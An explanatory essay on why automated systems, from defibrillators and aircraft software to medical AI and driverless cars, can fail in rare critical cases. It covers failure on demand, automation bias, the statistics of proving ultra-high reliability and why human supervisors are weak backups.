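# Reliability failures of automated systems in high-stakes use

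## What it means for a machine to be reliable when it is needed

Automated systems gather information, make decisions or carry out actions with little help from a person. Examples include autopilots, fire alarms, hospital monitors and AI programs that suggest a diagnosis. Most of them work well most of the time, but reliability in high-stakes use concerns the few occasions when a life depends on the machine. If it fails then, the people nearby may not realise in time. Engineers, psychologists and accident investigators have studied such occasions for decades.

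The automated external defibrillator, which delivers a shock to restart the heart of a person in cardiac arrest, is a plain example. It may hang on the wall of a sports club, station or village hall for years before anyone needs it, and then it has to work almost at once. Resuscitation Council UK (2026) reports that using one within three to five minutes of the collapse can increase survival by up to 70%.

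In November 2025, *The Observer* described the case of Russell Hudgell, a 56-year-old player who collapsed at a tennis club in Sheffield. People went for the club's defibrillator, but its battery had too little charge, and he died at the scene. The coroner, Tanyka Rawden, found that shocks would probably have worked and that Hudgell "would not have died when he did". She thought it possible, but not probable, that he would have lived another 30 days.

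A similar device might hang on its wall for five years, only for its battery to go flat ten days before anyone needs it. It would have been ready on more than 99% of days but would still fail on the one day it was needed. Engineers therefore count the failures of such equipment per demand. A *demand* is an occasion on which someone or something calls on a system to do its job, and a *failure on demand* occurs when the system does not do it. A spare tyre that is flat when its owner needs it at the roadside has failed on demand, even if it travelled thousands of miles in the car boot without trouble.

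One can learn little about the probability of failure on demand from a single failed attempt. Estimating it requires many demands on many devices, more than a club that sees one cardiac arrest in twenty years will ever record.

A *critical case* is one in which an error causes severe or irreversible harm. Whether a case is critical depends on the situation in which the machine is used. If a satellite navigation system misses a turning, the two-minute delay hardly matters on a trip to the shops, but it may kill a passenger who is bleeding. A system can have a very low error rate overall and a high one in critical cases, if these are rare or differ from the rest.

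### Two questions

Judging whether a machine is reliable when it is needed means asking whether it works in the critical case and, if it does not, whether anyone notices in time. These questions are easy to confuse, but a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the other.

The Irish Examiner's *Warning over defibrillator batteries* reports that a diving club member told the Cork City coroner's court he had checked the defibrillator about ten days before a dive, and it had indicated that everything was in order. The battery went flat a few days before the dive, and the device failed as club members tried to save John McNally. The British Heart Foundation's *Am I responsible if my defibrillator was unavailable when it was needed?* (2024) lists a battery expiring between regular checks among the ways a defibrillator can fail even when its owner is careful.

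Frequent checks can make a device much less likely to fail when it is needed. Suppose that one defibrillator in ten goes flat each year, on a random day, and that owners check and repair their devices once a year. A flat device then stays dead for half a year on average, so about 5% of devices are dead at any moment (0.1 × 0.5), and a bystander who needs one on a random day faces a 5% probability of failure on demand. If owners check every week instead, the average dead period falls to half a week and the probability to about 0.1%, even though the batteries go flat just as often.

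Knowledge of a fault must also reach the person who can act on it. After another death, a coroner wrote in the *Mackenzie Cooper Prevention of future deaths report* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2023) that England's ambulance services had no clear system for learning which public defibrillators were out of service, and so might direct a caller to one that could not be used, "as in this case". A defibrillator's fault must be known before the emergency, while a pilot may have seconds to learn of a fault and a doctor has until the treatment begins.

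People often treat a human supervisor as the backup for a machine. A backup is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the machine. A *common-cause failure* is one cause that disables a system and its backup together. For example, someone who sets two alarm clocks but plugs both into the same socket has no protection against a power cut. A supervisor who judges a machine only by its own display has a similar problem, because a faulty sensor gives both of them wrong information. A person who mostly watches a dependable machine also gets little practice at taking over from it, a difficulty the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983.

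### Following the machine too readily

Many automated systems are *decision aids*, which advise, warn or rank options but leave the decision to a person, as a satnav does when it proposes a route. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking other available evidence, and it produces two kinds of error. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a driver changes lane because the blind-spot light is off, without checking the mirror that would have shown a motorcycle. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong machine recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a driver follows the satnav past a no-entry sign.

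Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, count an error as automation bias only if evidence against the machine was available. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may show automation bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree, but not if nothing contradicts the instruction. They would also exclude errors by an operator whose workload left no reasonable chance to check. A wrong decision after wrong advice is therefore not by itself proof of bias, which matters for anyone who counts such errors.

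Researchers disagree about why people follow a machine's wrong advice. Some say people use the automated cue to save mental effort, and others say they trust the machine too much. Jovchevski and his colleagues accept both explanations and distinguish a weak form, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of it and follow the machine anyway. They cite experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, which suggest that the explanation depends on how easy the contrary information is to get. Belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted who followed wrong advice when that information was easy to get, but attention and effort mattered more when people had to work for it. Moving the contrary evidence to the middle of the screen may therefore help inattentive users but do little for those who trust the machine too much.

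*Complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. A shopper who never reads the receipt is not complacent if the till makes one mistake in a thousand items and the mistake costs a pound, but a pharmacist who never reads the printed labels is complacent even if the printer makes mistakes less often than the till. Anyone who alleges complacency after an accident therefore has to estimate how often a sensible person would have checked, as well as establish how often the operator did.

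### Alarms that are mostly false

People also ignore machines that are right, and frequent false alarms give them good reason to. The *sensitivity* of a test or alarm is the share of real problems that it detects. Its *positive predictive value* is the share of its alarms that are for real problems. A smoke alarm above a cooker that detects every fire has perfect sensitivity, but its positive predictive value is low if it goes off two hundred times for toast before it goes off for a fire.

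The two figures come apart whenever the problem is rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, pointed this out for cars: even a warning system with a high detection rate and few false alarms can leave the probability of a real collision, given an alarm, quite low, because collisions are so uncommon. With *s* for the sensitivity, *f* for the share of harmless situations that set off the alarm and *p* for the share of situations that are dangerous, the positive predictive value is

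*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose one in 10,000 approaches to another car is dangerous, and a collision alarm goes off in 99% of the dangerous approaches and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million approaches, the alarm catches 99 of the 100 dangerous ones but also goes off in 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. An engineer who reports 99% sensitivity is right, and so is a driver who has learned that the alarm is usually false. If the driver therefore ignores a real alarm, the danger is not averted even though the alarm worked.

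### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named these patterns, and the field still uses their terms. *Use* is operators choosing to turn automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect of automation that could help. They named false alarms as its common cause, often because whoever set the alarm's threshold had not considered how rare the condition is. *Abuse* is designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever the machine does not do, like an attendant watching a dozen self-service tills. Parasuraman and Riley added that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which is a reason to be careful with any finding of "operator error".

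*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, examines how people come to rely on machines too much or too little. It defines *trust* as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Reliance* is the behaviour of depending on that agent. Trust and reliance often differ. A nervous passenger takes the lift because she cannot climb ten floors, and a man who fully trusts his dishwasher washes a single cup by hand. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is overtrust, which may lead to misuse. Trust that falls short of it is distrust, which may lead to disuse.

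On their account, trust needs *resolution* and *specificity* as well as a correct average level. Resolution means that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and specificity means that trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment. Someone who believes tomorrow's weather forecast but doubts the one for ten days ahead has what the later literature calls *calibrated trust*, which rises and falls with how likely the machine is to be right in the case at hand. Someone who trusts every forecast equally may be right on average, but will trust tomorrow's forecast too little and the ten-day forecast too much. In critical cases, specificity is the harder requirement to meet, because the user needs to sense that this case is one of the few that the machine gets wrong.

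Lee and See also report evidence against treating complacency as a character flaw. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, where the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire meant to measure a tendency toward complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

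*Over-reliance* is following the machine when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. Jovchevski and his co-authors note that most of the studies that explain automation bias by overtrust do not address under-reliance. Other psychologists have studied it as algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm err may override it even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgment. A remedy that only teaches people to be suspicious of the machine can make under-reliance worse.

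### Terms for AI systems, and the kinds of evidence

Many of the newest cases come from medicine, because researchers now report AI systems that diagnose better than doctors. Several of these are *large language models* (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which are trained on text and answer in text. An *agent* is an LLM-based system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, for instance by searching for flights, comparing them and filling in the booking form. Researchers often test such systems on *vignettes*, which are short written patient cases. One error they look for is *under-triage*, advising less urgent care than the case requires, as when a chatbot tells a man with crushing chest pain to book an appointment for next week. They also measure *consistency*, which is getting the same outcome when the same task is run again. A chatbot asked twice for a packing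 list may produce two different lists, which is harmless, but the same inconsistency in a drug dose could be harmful.

The evidence on these questions comes from very different methods. Theorists can calculate how many successes a system must show before its failures can be called rare, and can give reasons why a human backup will be weak. Experimenters can establish causes because they decide at random who receives wrong advice, but their volunteers know they are in a study and usually meet more failures in an afternoon than a working pilot meets in years. Tests of AI on vignettes measure its errors on cases that someone chose and wrote down. Trials in clinics are closer to practice, but most are too small to catch a rare disaster. Records of systems in everyday use, including those on defibrillator failures, give frequencies only for failures that someone noticed and reported. Accident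 investigators can reconstruct a failure step by step, including what the display showed and who was looking at it, but they study events that ended badly, so their reports cannot show how often a person caught the same fault.

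## Theory: why good average results do not show that a machine works in an emergency

An average gives every case the same weight, so errors in a rare kind of case hardly change it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are critical cases. A machine is right in 98% of the routine cases but only half of the critical ones, while a doctor is right in 95% of both.

| | Cases | Machine's errors | Doctor's errors |
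|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 980 | about 20 | 49 |
| Critical | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | about 30 | 50 |

Over 1,000 cases, the machine scores 97% and the doctor 95%, but the machine misses ten critical cases and the doctor misses one. The doctor therefore makes 29 more routine errors, and the machine makes nine more critical ones. The doctor does less harm if a critical error is more than about three times as bad as a routine one, which is clearly true if a routine error leads to a second appointment and a critical one leads to a death.

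The machine's score also depends on who the patients are. In an emergency department where one patient in five is a critical case, the same machine would be right only 88% of the time, while the doctor would still be right 95% of the time. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a computer program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used, so the same operating system may be much more reliable at one site than at another.

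### Equipment that waits for an emergency

The earlier calculation for defibrillator batteries is one case of a general formula. Suppose that a standby unit breaks down at a rate of *λ* per year while idle, and that its owner tests it every *T* years and repairs any fault at once. At a time *t* after a test, the probability that the unit is dead is 1 − e^(−*λt*), which is close to *λt* when that number is small. It climbs from zero just after one test to about *λT* just before the next. An emergency at a random moment therefore finds the unit dead with a probability of about

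*λT* / 2.

A unit with a failure rate of 0.02 a year has a 1% probability of failure on demand if the owner tests it every year, and 5% if the owner tests it every five years. These figures hold only if the test finds every fault. If the owner only checks that a green light is on, any fault that leaves the light on will go unnoticed until someone needs the unit.

An owner who finds 1% too high may buy a second unit. If the two units fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time *t* is (*λt*)², which averages *λ*²*T*²/3 between tests. With yearly tests, that average is 0.013%, or one emergency in 7,500.

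If 10% of each unit's failures have a common cause, such as a flood in the room where both stand, common-cause failures happen at a rate of 0.002 a year. They add 0.002/2, or 0.1%, to the chance that neither unit works in an emergency. Independent failures add only 0.018²/3, or about 0.011%. The total is about 0.11%, which is eight times the figure for fully independent units, and the common cause accounts for nine-tenths of it. A third unit in the same room would lower the total only to 0.10%, so the owner would do better to move one of the two units to another room.

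### Programs that fail together

A second copy of a computer program does not protect against a mistake in the program, because both copies contain it. Engineers therefore proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write several programs to the same specification and the system acts on the majority answer. If three programs fail independently and each fails on one input in a thousand, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

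In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from simulated radar reflections, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a separate program that had already been tested on several million.

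Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them might be zero but forgot that it might also be 180 degrees. The programmers had worked separately but gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

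Littlewood and Strigini explain why programs can fail together even when their developers have copied nothing. Some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure is a sign that the input is hard and that the other program may fail too. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the rest. Each program fails on one input in 1,000, so someone who assumed independence would expect both to fail on one input in a million. The true figure is 1% × 10% × 10%, or one input in 10,000.

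Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether their finding would extend to other problems. The programs were at most 1,004 lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

Extra versions would still have reduced failures in the experiment. Its published counts imply that a single program failed on about 700 tests in a million, on average, while at least two of three programs picked at random from the 27 would have failed together on about 37. Voting would therefore have removed about 95% of the failures, although only about one in a million tests would still have failed if the programs had failed independently. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov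 and Strigini, also reports clear evidence of some gain over a single version.

Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing many versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with this again because large language models have made programs much cheaper to write. But if one model writes all the versions, they may well share its errors.

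### What a run of successes proves

A machine that fails with probability *p* on each trial has probability (1 − *p*)^*n* of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure. For small *p*, this is about *e*^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the *rule of three*: after *n* trials with no failures, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

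The rule shows how little the test on 1,000 patients may reveal about critical cases. Even if the machine had diagnosed all 20 of them correctly, its error rate in such cases could still be as high as 14%. (The rule gives 15%, but it is only approximate for small numbers.) To show that the machine misses fewer critical cases than the doctor, who misses 5%, testers would need about 60 in a row without an error. They would have to go through about 3,000 patients to find that many, unless they deliberately collected critical cases. For a target of one miss in 1,000, they would need 3,000 critical cases without an error, and so about 150,000 patients. If the machine made one mistake, they would need about 4,700 critical cases.

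Tests of AI systems are often too short to support the claims people might want to base on them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight public sets of prompts that developers use to try to provoke harmful answers from a model. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would give none on the 313 prompts of one set, StrongREJECT, 73% of the time. Even the largest set, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to show with 95% confidence that a model's rate of harmful answers is below one in 1,000. Seven of the eight sets are large enough to show a rate below one in 100, which takes 299 prompts.

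The rule of three also requires independent trials. Thirty correct answers to rewordings of one question are weaker evidence that a chatbot is reliable than thirty correct answers to different questions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops a statistical method for test results that may depend on one another.

### A billion hours and 275 million miles

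Civil aircraft are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini do not think this unreasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. But it is hard to show that a system meets the requirement. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on a single machine.

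Testing more machines at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian method, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. The observer would have to see it run for a billion hours without failing before giving it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

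Finding and repairing faults gets slower as a program improves, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, so a program's earlier record does not automatically apply after the repair.

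*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, contains the best-known calculation for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, their developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

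That is the easiest case, because it assumes nobody dies. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. If they were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock calculate that far fewer miles are needed to test for less serious harm. Developers could show in 1.6 million failure-free miles that their cars have no more reported crashes than human drivers. A good record on minor crashes is therefore far easier to obtain than one on deaths, but it shows that deaths are rare only if cars with few minor crashes also have few fatal ones. Driverless taxis have since covered many miles with passengers, but they provided that evidence only after their release.

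### Why emergencies differ from tests

All these calculations assume that the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. This assumption often fails in emergencies, in part because they produce inputs that nobody thought to test. An engineer who knows that a bridge can carry ten tonnes can be confident that it will carry nine. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity, so a program may handle two similar inputs correctly and fail on one that lies between them.

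*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a procedure for certifying that an AI system is safe to release, based on the probability of a new kind of failure. It counts a failure as new if the developer's existing precautions would not deal with it. The procedure assumes independent test inputs, and a low estimate from ordinary inputs would be weak evidence that such failures are unlikely in an emergency that produces very different inputs.

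The event that creates the need for a machine can also damage it. Suppose a hospital's backup generator fails in 1% of ordinary power cuts, but one cut in twenty is caused by a flood that also disables the generator half the time. The generator then fails in 3.45% of all power cuts, and floods account for nearly three-quarters of those failures. Monthly tests on dry days would show a failure rate of 1%, however long they continued.

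Even a machine that works may depend on people who have too much to do. For example, a remote operator might look after 20 driverless cars, each of which needs a minute of help every hour. On a normal day the operator is busy for a third of the time and most cars get help almost immediately. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and all 20 cars stop together, the last one waits 19 minutes, a delay that testing one car at a time would not reveal.

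### Perrow and the high-reliability theorists

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems small faults will almost certainly combine into a serious accident sooner or later, even if everyone tries hard to be safe. He thought the danger greatest in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads before anyone has time to stop it. Perrow considered the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant normal in this sense.

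His argument also casts doubt on the usual remedy of adding safety devices, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. An extra device may also encourage managers to put off repairs, since they know the system will keep running without its backup. The common-cause calculation above can include only causes that someone has thought of, such as floods, because nobody can assign a share of failures to an interaction that no one has imagined.

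Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other theorists of *high-reliability organisations* replied that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. Their studies included air traffic control and the flight decks of US Navy aircraft carriers. They attributed the low accident rates to constant training, overlapping checks, and a culture in which junior staff can halt an operation that looks wrong.

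The evidence does not easily show which side is right, because an organisation with a good record can still have an accident later. By the rule of three, 50 years without a disaster at one organisation show only that disasters happen there less than about once in 17 years. Both sides can cite the history of nuclear weapons, which the political scientist Scott Sagan reviewed in 1993, because no accidental nuclear war took place but several incidents might have led to one. Commercial flying is better evidence for the optimists, since it became much safer over decades in which cockpits grew more complex, and there are enough flights to make the trend clear.

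The success of high-reliability organisations such as air traffic control is weak evidence about equipment such as a village hall's defibrillator. Air traffic controllers practise the critical task every day and soon hear about mistakes, but the people responsible for the defibrillator do neither.

### Can other evidence replace test hours?

Since nobody can test for a billion hours, engineers look for other grounds for confidence. One option is a mathematical proof, which can cover every possible input. Proofs sometimes contain errors, though Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to make these much rarer. They saw a more basic problem, which is that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings that someone must assume is right. An engineer might prove that a drug pump never exceeds the dose a nurse enters, but the proof does not protect the patient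 if the nurse uses the wrong units. The assumption is hardest to justify for tasks such as driving, where no one can write down exactly what every pedestrian looks like.

Simulation makes much longer tests possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that fast, cheap computers had eased the limits they had described 20 years earlier. But the results are only as reliable as the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer is correct. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out a condition that causes fatal failures, a trillion simulated hours cannot raise confidence above 99% without further evidence about the simulator itself.

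Those who rely on redundancy must assume that the separate parts fail independently, or know how strongly their failures are linked. Butler and Finelli give an example with three programs that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the programs are independent, the probability that the system fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

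Tests cannot easily show whether programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. Testers who ran them for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. If they concluded that the programs were independent, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

Prior evidence, such as a developer's record with similar products, can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem, assuming the developer already has good reason to think the car is safe. In its example, the distance the car must drive without a death fell from 275 million miles to 69 million. But when the calculation allowed for 43 deaths during the test, the same method required 10 to 20 times as many miles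 as the other methods. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also concludes that prior evidence could make road testing feasible only if confidence is already fairly high. One of the researchers behind the reworked calculation wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, that strong claims "remain hard to prove".

Such strong confidence is difficult to justify from past successes alone. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced a sufficiently reliable product *n* times out of *n*. An observer who began with no opinion should put the probability of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, so the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew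 of no good way to measure similarity between programs.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that probabilities are useful for dealing with mistakes in design, because without them nobody can say which methods make accidents rarer. They were disagreeing with practitioners who conclude that engineers should set probabilities aside and simply follow the best available methods. They also corrected readers who thought they had claimed a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, explaining that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. A short program in a nuclear shutdown system is a much easier case than a national air traffic network.

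Their most practical suggestion was to design systems so that no single program has to be extraordinarily reliable. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry allowed engineers to assume a failure probability no lower than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, with separate safety mechanisms providing the rest of the required reliability. About 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure.

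The reliability target can also be lower where the human alternative is poor. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk to patients. A hospital could gather enough cases to test whether a robot met this lower target, if it counted the critical operations separately.

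## Theory: why a human supervisor often fails as the backup

When engineers cannot show that a machine is reliable enough, they often ask a person to watch it and take over if it fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this person is likely to do the job badly. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Her argument starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and tries to replace them, but still leaves them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". A plant may then run automatically on ordinary days and need a person only for start-up and emergencies.

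The operator is left with two jobs: watching the machine, and taking over when it goes wrong.

### Taking over

Manual skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a novice when it fails. An experienced operator can change a process setting with few adjustments and move the output smoothly to its new level, while a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. An operator who is out of practice also struggles to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Emergencies usually call for unusual actions too, so Bainbridge argued that the operator then needs more skill than average and a lighter workload.

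Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades, because people remember best what they use often. Suppose an operator used to handle 200 disturbances a year by hand. If a controller handles 99% of them, the operator is left with two a year, and if it handles 99.9%, with one every five years. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Researchers have since looked for a similar loss of skill among endoscopists who use AI.

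Even a skilled operator has to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over at once has to act on very little information.

### Watching

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. But a supervisor doesn't need perfect attention to be useful, so how far and how quickly attention falls matters more.

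An alarm can monitor the system instead of the operator, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some managers try to keep operators attentive by making them write readings in a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank has a growing leak, and the controller keeps the level steady by opening the inlet valve further. The level gauge looks normal until the valve is fully open, and by then there may be little time to act. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

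Bainbridge saw a more serious problem in asking a person to check a computer that makes better decisions than the person does. If human judgement is not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the supervisor can know which of them to accept. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, so her description of this job as "an impossible task" is too strong for some work. A pharmacist may recognise a tenfold overdose without being able to calculate the ideal dose. Her point applies better to a computer's estimate of a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack, which a doctor cannot check by looking at the patient.

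### Out of the loop

Researchers use the term *out-of-the-loop performance problem* for the difficulties people have when they must take over from an automated system they were supervising. These people have lost some of their skill and *situation awareness* (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next). They often have too little time to recover either.

How long an operator has to diagnose a failure depends on the process. An operator who needs ten minutes can supervise a plant that takes an hour to become dangerous, but not one that takes a minute. Where stopping is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended that the plant shut itself down. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its crew may have to take over by hand, as the pilots of Air France 447 did in 2009. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If that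 was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. When failures develop somewhat more slowly, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they can perform them without thinking.

*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* notes that the out-of-the-loop problem is still hard to quantify after decades of research. One difficulty is that a supervisor can fail at several points. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, divides the work into monitoring and intervention. The supervisor must have the right information, notice and interpret the relevant part, and then be able to stop or correct the machine.

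Moderate losses at each step of a supervisor's response compound into a large one. If a supervisor notices 80% of a machine's faults, correctly diagnoses 70% of those, and acts in time on 70% of the faults diagnosed, the supervisor corrects only 39% of all faults (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7).

### The arithmetic of a human check

Suppose a machine that reads X-rays misses 5% of fractures, and a radiologist working alone misses 10%. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 0.5% of fractures (0.05 × 0.10), and a hospital might expect that rate when the radiologist checks the machine. But if the radiologist catches only 40% of the machine's misses, 3% of fractures get through (0.05 × 0.60). This is six times the expected rate, though still lower than the rate for either alone.

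In general, if a machine errs with probability *p* and the person catches a share *q* of its errors, the probability that an error remains is

*p*(1 − *q*).

The formula leaves out cases in which the machine is right and the person overrules it. These cases would add to the errors that remain.

An attentive radiologist may still catch only 40% of the machine's misses if both tend to miss the same fractures. Suppose one fracture in ten is hard to see. The machine misses half of the hard ones and none of the others, while the radiologist misses 60% of the hard ones and about 4% of the others. The machine then misses 5% of all fractures and the radiologist about 10%, as before. Both miss the same 3% (10% × 50% × 60%), so the radiologist catches 40% of the machine's misses, even when examining every image as carefully as when working alone. To measure the effect of inattention, researchers could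 show radiologists the same images without the machine's answers and count how many of the machine's misses they find.

The combination can also be worse than the person alone in critical cases. The diagnostic machine in the earlier example missed half of the critical cases, while the doctor missed 5%. If a doctor who relied on that machine caught 40% of its misses, the two together would miss 30% of critical cases, six times as many as the doctor would miss alone. The hospital might still report fewer errors overall.

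### Inattention, or a sensible use of time?

Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency appears when an operator's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A pilot who is steering and managing fuel has little attention left for a gauge that the computer monitors. In automation bias, people pay too little attention to evidence against the machine's advice, and may look at that evidence without taking it in. If nothing bad follows, they may pay even less attention next time. Parasuraman and Manzey found both effects in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

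Their account of complacency concerns busy operators. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that attentional capacity shrinks when the workload is low. An idle supervisor would then have less attention available just when a fault demands more.

Others object to treating reduced checking as a fault. Moray and Inagaki wrote in 2000, in a passage quoted in *Complacency* by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing signals when poor system design may be responsible. An operator who checks a reliable machine less often may also be using limited time sensibly. The average loss a check prevents is the chance of an error, times the chance that the check catches it, times the loss an uncaught error would cause. The check is worth making only if that figure exceeds the value of the time it takes.

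Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 90% of errors, and each uncaught error causes 100 minutes of extra work. If the machine errs 5% of the time, a check saves 4.5 minutes on average and is worth making. If the machine errs 0.5% of the time, a check saves only 27 seconds on average, so a sensible person would skip it. Someone who checks only when a check saves more time than it takes will therefore miss some errors.

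A sensible choice for the operator may be bad for others, because an error that loses a checker a small bonus may kill a patient. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) presents a mathematical model of people who check an AI system's work and are paid according to the accuracy of the result. As the system improves, careful checking makes less difference to accuracy and therefore to pay. If pay rises by a fixed amount for each correct result, the minimum pay needed to keep people checking is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate, so it rises fiftyfold when the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%. More complicated payment rules based only on accuracy do not remove the problem, although the minimum they require may grow more slowly.

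Yin and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the tasks and paying people to catch them. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Yin and colleagues' model assumes perfectly rational checkers and does not include this loss of trust.

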